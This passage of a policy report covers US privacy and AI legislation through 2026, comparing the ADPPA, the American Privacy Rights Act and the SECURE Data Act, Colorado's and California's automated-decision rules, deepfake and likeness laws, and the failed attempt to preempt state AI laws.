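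California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day, but they cover fewer systems. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explained that they apply only when a system substantially replaces human judgment. Colorado's law also applies to systems that "guide or assist" a decision, if their influence on it is more than trivial. If a recruiter understands a software ranking, considers it along with other information and has the authority to reject it, California's rules would not apply to the employer's system, but Colorado's law probably would. The same difference in wording would have determined how many companies Espinel's proposal covered.

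How much Colorado's law will change is still uncertain. In October 2026 the attorney general's office published draft rules and said it would focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objected that this promise did not bind the office. Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026) asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the date companies must start complying with them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, and two other organizations asked for stronger rules.

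Colorado's experience weakens Espinel's claim that Congress could quickly pass an AI law based on impact assessments. The state passed such a law but replaced it before any company had to comply. The new law does not center on these assessments, so it does not provide a practical test of Espinel and Kak's disagreement about them.

### Voice, face and likeness

Clark Gregg, who played Agent Coulson in Marvel's films, testified while SAG-AFTRA was negotiating with the studios over AI. In his statement, he argued that a person's voice, face and even way of walking are biometric data that the law should protect. Performances circulate online, some illegally, and AI companies use them to train models that can imitate the performer without consent or payment. He saw this as a violation of privacy and unfair competition for work, since a performer may lose a job to a copy of himself.

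He said the problem affects everyone. Criminals use stolen voices to defraud grandmothers and company executives, and the risk grows as more companies use voices and faces to verify people's identities. SAG-AFTRA wanted anyone who holds such data to explain how they store it, who can access it, and what happens to it after a contract ends or a breach occurs.

The Hill reported that someone had recently sent Gregg a lifelike fake that appeared to show him performing "acrobatic pornography". He joked about the abs it had given him but called it "terrifying", and said he was disturbed that it was online when his daughter was too. He told members that someone who could do this to him could also make a president appear to say something dangerous during a crisis.

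The ADPPA would have only partly helped Gregg. Its protection of biometric data would have restricted companies that extracted voice prints or face templates from his films, but it gave nobody a general right over a finished imitation of their voice or face. Gregg recognized this limit and asked Congress, in addition to the bill's protections, to prevent the misuse of creators' "digital identity", including their performances, and to protect their intellectual property from AI systems that copy it.

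The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, has since made it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including images made with AI. Earlier laws generally covered intimate images of real people but not realistic forgeries, as the House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up* noted. The Act also requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. Gregg could now use it against a video like the one he described, but not against a fake advertisement or a cloned voice, and it does not restrict the use of his films to train a model.

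The NO FAKES bill would go further. It would create a federal intellectual property right in a person's voice and likeness, according to McDermott's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026). Platforms would have to remove AI-generated deepfakes that the person shown had not licensed, Roll Call reported in *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). This would cover fakes like the dental advertisement that used Tom Hanks's likeness, which both Gregg and Leibowitz mentioned. The bill would offer less to performers who object to developers training AI on their recordings, because the new right concerns only imitations of a person.

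The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026. Some senators were concerned about its effect on free speech but believed they could resolve the problem before a full Senate vote, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*. The full Senate does not appear to have voted on the bill by early December.

Until a federal law passes, performers depend on state laws such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which prohibits using AI to copy artists' voices without their consent. A 2025 House proposal would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript Senate Holds Hearing on AI Deepfakes and the NO FAKES Act* records that Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican and a sponsor of NO FAKES, objected that Congress should not suspend state laws before passing a federal law to replace them.

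## How the privacy bills of 2024 and 2026 treated AI

Members of Congress drafted another two comprehensive privacy bills after the October 2023 hearing. The American Privacy Rights Act of 2024 at first went further than the ADPPA on algorithms, but the committee dropped the algorithm provisions within three months. The SECURE Data Act, which House Republicans introduced in April 2026, would give people a narrow right to refuse automated decisions but would not require companies to assess their algorithms.

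| | ADPPA (2022) | American Privacy Rights Act (2024) | SECURE Data Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data minimization | Use only what a requested product or a listed purpose requires | Similar rule | Collect only what the company's disclosed purposes require |
| Discrimination | New ban on discriminatory uses of data | New ban in April, removed in June | Refers to existing federal law |
| Algorithm assessments | Required for some users and developers | Required in April, removed in June | None |
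| Preemption | Broad, with 19 exempted categories | Broad, with exemptions | Any state law that "relates to" the bill |
| Right to sue | For some violations, after a delay | For some violations | None |

### The American Privacy Rights Act

Maria Cantwell, whose criticism had helped to stop the ADPPA in the Senate, negotiated the 2024 bill with Cathy McMorris Rodgers. They published a draft on 7 April. Its minimization rule worked much like the ADPPA's, and individuals could again sue over some violations. In *Testimony of Caitriona Fitzgerald* (2026), Fitzgerald, EPIC's deputy director, called the right to sue in both bills a "heavily negotiated compromise" that allowed court orders and actual damages. Unlike the ADPPA, the 2024 bill would have displaced Illinois's biometric privacy law, according to Quinlan's *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (2026), but people in Illinois could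 have claimed the same damages under the federal law.

The April draft repeated the ADPPA's ban on discriminatory uses of data and both its duties to review algorithms. Under a new provision that was not in the ADPPA, a company that used an algorithm to make or "facilitate" a consequential decision would also have had to tell the person concerned and let them opt out.

The draft defined these decisions almost exactly as Espinel had asked in 2023. The word "facilitate" also covered software that only advises, which her version had left out. A large landlord, for instance, would have had to let an applicant refuse a tenant-screening score even if a manager made the final choice.

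In May, Bilirakis's subcommittee sent the full committee a revised draft that still contained the ban on discrimination, the algorithm reviews and the right to opt out of consequential decisions. The version that the committee released on 20 June had none of these provisions. Rodgers introduced the bill as H.R. 8818 on 25 June, and the committee planned to vote on it two days later.

Dozens of civil rights and privacy groups asked the committee to postpone the vote because of the deletions. House Republican leaders opposed the bill for other reasons, and Steve Scalise, the majority leader, objected to the private right of action. Rodgers canceled the session minutes before it was due to start. The June changes had reduced support for the bill among civil rights groups but still allowed the lawsuits that Republican leaders disliked. A committee vote would have achieved little if those leaders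 then kept the bill off the floor.

The June version dropped the algorithmic accountability that Pallone had asked for in 2023. It would still have limited the customer data a company could use to train a model, which was a large part of Kak's case. But it would have done little about a biased model trained on data the company was allowed to use.

Cantwell's Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on 11 July 2024 titled "The Need to Protect Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant". Kak testified again, alongside Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, and representatives of Mozilla and a trade association of app developers. She argued that AI had given companies new reasons to collect and reuse personal data, which made a minimization rule more urgent. The hearing did not revive the House bill, which lapsed in January 2025, when Rodgers also retired from Congress.

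### The attempt to bar state AI laws

Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, succeeded Rodgers as chair. In May 2025, without first passing a privacy law, his committee added a clause to that year's budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems for ten years. The clause exempted general laws that treat AI like any other technology, but it would have blocked Colorado's 2024 act.

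Unlike the ADPPA, which would have replaced state rules with federal ones, the 2025 clause would have suspended state rules without replacing them. The committee approved its part of the budget bill by 30 votes to 24, and the House passed the whole bill by 215 to 214 on 22 May.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who now chaired the Commerce Committee, rewrote the clause as a condition on federal broadband money. He and Marsha Blackburn then agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for laws on child safety and on people's likenesses, but she withdrew her support within days. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to strike the clause, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting against it.

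Opposition to federal preemption was weaker than the margin suggests, since even Cruz voted to strike his own clause once the compromise collapsed. In December 2025 President Trump pursued the same aim by executive order, directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot displace a state law by itself, so Republicans who wanted a single national standard still needed an act of Congress.

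### What the SECURE Data Act would do

Guthrie had set up a privacy working group in February 2025, according to Zweifel-Keegan and Botero's *SECURE Data Act* (2026). John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, led it. The group received more than 250 written submissions and consulted at least 170 organizations, but all its members were Republicans. Joyce introduced its bill, H.R. 8413, on 21 April 2026.

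The U.S. House of Representatives' *SECURE Data Act* (2026) would apply to a company that handles the data of more than 200,000 consumers a year and has at least $25 million in yearly revenue. For companies that earn a quarter or more of their revenue from selling personal data, the threshold is 100,000 consumers. The bill exempts nonprofits, which the ADPPA would have covered, and financial institutions subject to existing privacy law, so the lending bank in Espinel's 2023 example would not be covered. A companion bill would update the privacy rules for finance, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Contextualizing the Proposed SECURE Data Act in the State Privacy Landscape* explained.

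The 2026 bill's minimization rule limits collection to what is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for the purposes disclosed to the consumer, which the company chooses. The ADPPA measured necessity against the product a person had requested or a list of purposes written by Congress. Under the 2026 bill, a secondary use needs consent only if it is neither reasonably necessary for the disclosed purpose nor compatible with it. Sensitive data generally requires consent from the start, but the ADPPA would not have accepted consent as a substitute for necessity.

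The 2026 bill forbids companies to process personal data in ways that violate existing federal laws against discrimination. The ADPPA's ban would have filled some gaps in those laws. For example, the federal statute on hotels, restaurants and theaters covers race, color, religion and national origin but not sex. The FTC could not enforce the 2026 clause and would have to pass complaints to other agencies.

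The bill's main provision on AI is a right to opt out of profiling, meaning automated analysis that evaluates or predicts things such as a person's health, finances or behavior. A company would have to notify people before using profiling for certain decisions and explain how to opt out. The right applies only if the decision involves "no human review, involvement, oversight, or intervention", so an employer or landlord could probably avoid it by having someone look over the software's recommendation. Colorado's new law, by contrast, covers systems that assist a human decision.

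The only decisions the bill covers are denials of a healthcare service, rented housing or a job. It leaves out credit, insurance and education. Even the reference to jobs may have little effect, because the bill's definition of a consumer excludes anyone acting "in a commercial or employment context".

The preemption clause would bar states from keeping or enforcing any law that "relates to the provisions of this Act", with no list of exceptions. The Supreme Court has called such wording "deliberately expansive", according to a Congressional Research Service report that Fitzgerald cited. Because the bill contains provisions on automated decisions, a company could argue that it displaces Colorado's law on the same subject. EPIC thought the bill might preempt state AI accountability laws, among others. The bill could thus permanently block some of the state AI laws that the 2025 clause would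 have blocked for ten years.

Only the FTC and state attorneys general could enforce the bill. They would first have to give a company written notice and 45 days to fix the violation. If the company fixed it and promised not to repeat it, the law would treat the violation as if it had never happened. Zweifel-Keegan and Botero reported that the bill's drafters defended the absence of private lawsuits by pointing out that the state laws they had used as a model do not allow them either.

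### The hearing of 3 June 2026

Bilirakis chaired the hearing on the bill, as he had the one in October 2023. His subcommittee had been renamed the Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade, and Schakowsky and Pallone were still the senior Democrats. In 2023 the two parties' leaders had broadly agreed on what a privacy law should do. StateScoop's *House subcommittee splits on SECURE Data Act that preempts state privacy laws* (2026) reports that this time they split along party lines.

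Kate Goodloe testified for BSA, the software association that Espinel had represented in 2023. BSA (2026) urged Congress to move the bill forward and praised its distinction between controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, the bill's term for service providers, which include many of BSA's members. The bill gives processors what Espinel had asked for, because its discrimination clause binds only controllers. A processor that starts to decide how the data is used becomes a controller, so the clause would cover some suppliers, but probably not one that only runs a biased model on a customer's instructions.

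BSA's support for the federal bill is harder to reconcile with Espinel's case for impact assessments, which relied partly on similar reviews under state privacy laws. By Fitzgerald's count, 19 of the 22 states with general privacy laws now require such reviews. The federal bill would not require them and would probably displace the state requirements.

Fitzgerald's main objection was to the minimization rule. She argued that tying it to disclosed purposes rewards companies for listing as many purposes as possible, as vaguely as possible, in policies few people read. She told members that every soccer league her eight-year-old joins requires her to download an app, and asked whether she should keep him from playing because she does not want her data used to train AI systems. Connecticut's attorney general had reached a similar view from enforcing a state law with the same wording, which he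 called an "exploitable standard".

He recommended Maryland's rule instead, which limits data collection to what a company needs for the product the customer has requested. Its language is based on the ADPPA, so the ADPPA's central rule is now law in one state. The 2026 bill would probably override Maryland's rule.

EPIC had supported the ADPPA and the American Privacy Rights Act despite disliking their preemption clauses, because it thought their rules were mostly stronger than state laws. Fitzgerald considered the 2026 bill weaker than the weakest state law and worse than having no federal law. She also criticized its 45-day period, which she said would let a company escape any penalty by stopping within the 45 days, even a company in the position of Allstate, the insurer Texas has sued, accusing it of secretly collecting and selling drivers' location data.

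Pallone called the preemption clause "sweeping". Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reported that he said it would stop Maryland from banning the sale of sensitive data and Californians from deleting their records from all data brokers in one step. In his view, it would also invalidate state laws on wiretapping, robocalls and children's online safety. He said the bill would lock in the "failed notice and consent status quo", which he had also criticized in 2023.

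Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who helped write the bill, responded to the comparison between the bill and the weakest state law. He said in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *CMT Subcommittee Holds Hearing on Establishing a Federal Data Privacy Law* that most states have no general privacy law, so the weakest existing standard is no standard. He is right that people in the 28 states without such a law would gain rights to see, correct and delete their data. That is a reason to pass a federal law, but not to prevent Maryland or California from going further.

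Republicans argued for preemption on the grounds that following many different laws was costly for businesses. Ashli Watts of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce said smaller companies could not realistically comply with so many. Kentucky's law had inspired the bill, and Joyce pointed out that the state's legislature had passed that law unanimously and a Democratic governor had signed it. Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, blamed Europe's stricter GDPR for a decline in technology start-ups there. Guthrie also rejected the European model and said the United States was competing with China.

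The bill's thresholds complicate the argument about small businesses. Its preemption clause isn't limited to the companies the bill covers, so a court could find that a firm too small to be covered by the federal law no longer has to follow its state's privacy law either. The bill offers these small firms voluntary codes of conduct.

Two Republicans had doubts about consent. Kat Cammack of Florida thought companies should have to get people's consent before sharing any of their data, while the bill mostly relies on people to opt out. Cliff Bentz of Oregon said he often scrolls quickly through online policies and clicks "yes". The bill defines consent as "freely given, specific, informed, and unambiguous", which would give a regulator some basis for challenging a clause buried in long terms of service. Unlike many state laws, however, it does not expressly rule out such clauses or manipulative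 designs.

### Stored voice recordings under the 2026 bill

Under the SECURE Data Act, a company could probably use its customers' old voice requests to train a general voice model for call centers, something the ADPPA would have blocked. The bill lets companies use personal data for internal research to develop "a product, service, or technology", even if they collected the data for a different product. A regulator could argue that training a model for sale is not internal research, but the bill does not define the term. For new recordings, the company could simply list AI training among its purposes in its privacy notice.

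The bill also does not include the ADPPA's requirement that companies dispose of data they no longer need. Customers could ask the company to delete their recordings, but the company might refuse because the research exception covers keeping data as well as using it.

Voice prints would lose protection too. The bill lists them as biometric data but excludes audio recordings and any data "generated therefrom", which seems to describe a voice print made from a stored recording. Companies would still generally need consent to use other sensitive data, such as a request that reveals a diagnosis. K&L Gates' *Is America Finally Getting a National Data Privacy Law* (2026) concluded that a fitness app could not quietly reuse health and location data to train an AI model. That follows from the consent rule, but the company could dispute it because the research exception applies to all personal data,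 with no separate treatment of sensitive data.

Customers could not sue over any of this. People in Illinois would probably also lose their state-law right to sue over voice prints, a right the ADPPA would have preserved.

### No privacy law by December 2026

The House committee did not advance the bill over the summer. LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) listed 11 Republican sponsors, no Democrats and no action after the bill's referral to committee in April. In late September Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals told Quinlan that the chance that Congress would pass a comprehensive privacy law before the end of the year was "vanishingly small". The bill was apparently still in committee in early December and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

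Meanwhile, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alabama have passed general privacy laws that take effect in 2027, and Vermont has passed a broader one that takes effect in 2028. Each new state law adds to the patchwork that Republicans want to replace and gives more members of Congress a home-state law to defend.

Federal oversight of AI went ahead without a privacy law. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release, as Lawfare described in October. On 29 September AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Such commitments may affect how these companies test their models, but they give customers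 no legal right to keep their data out of training.
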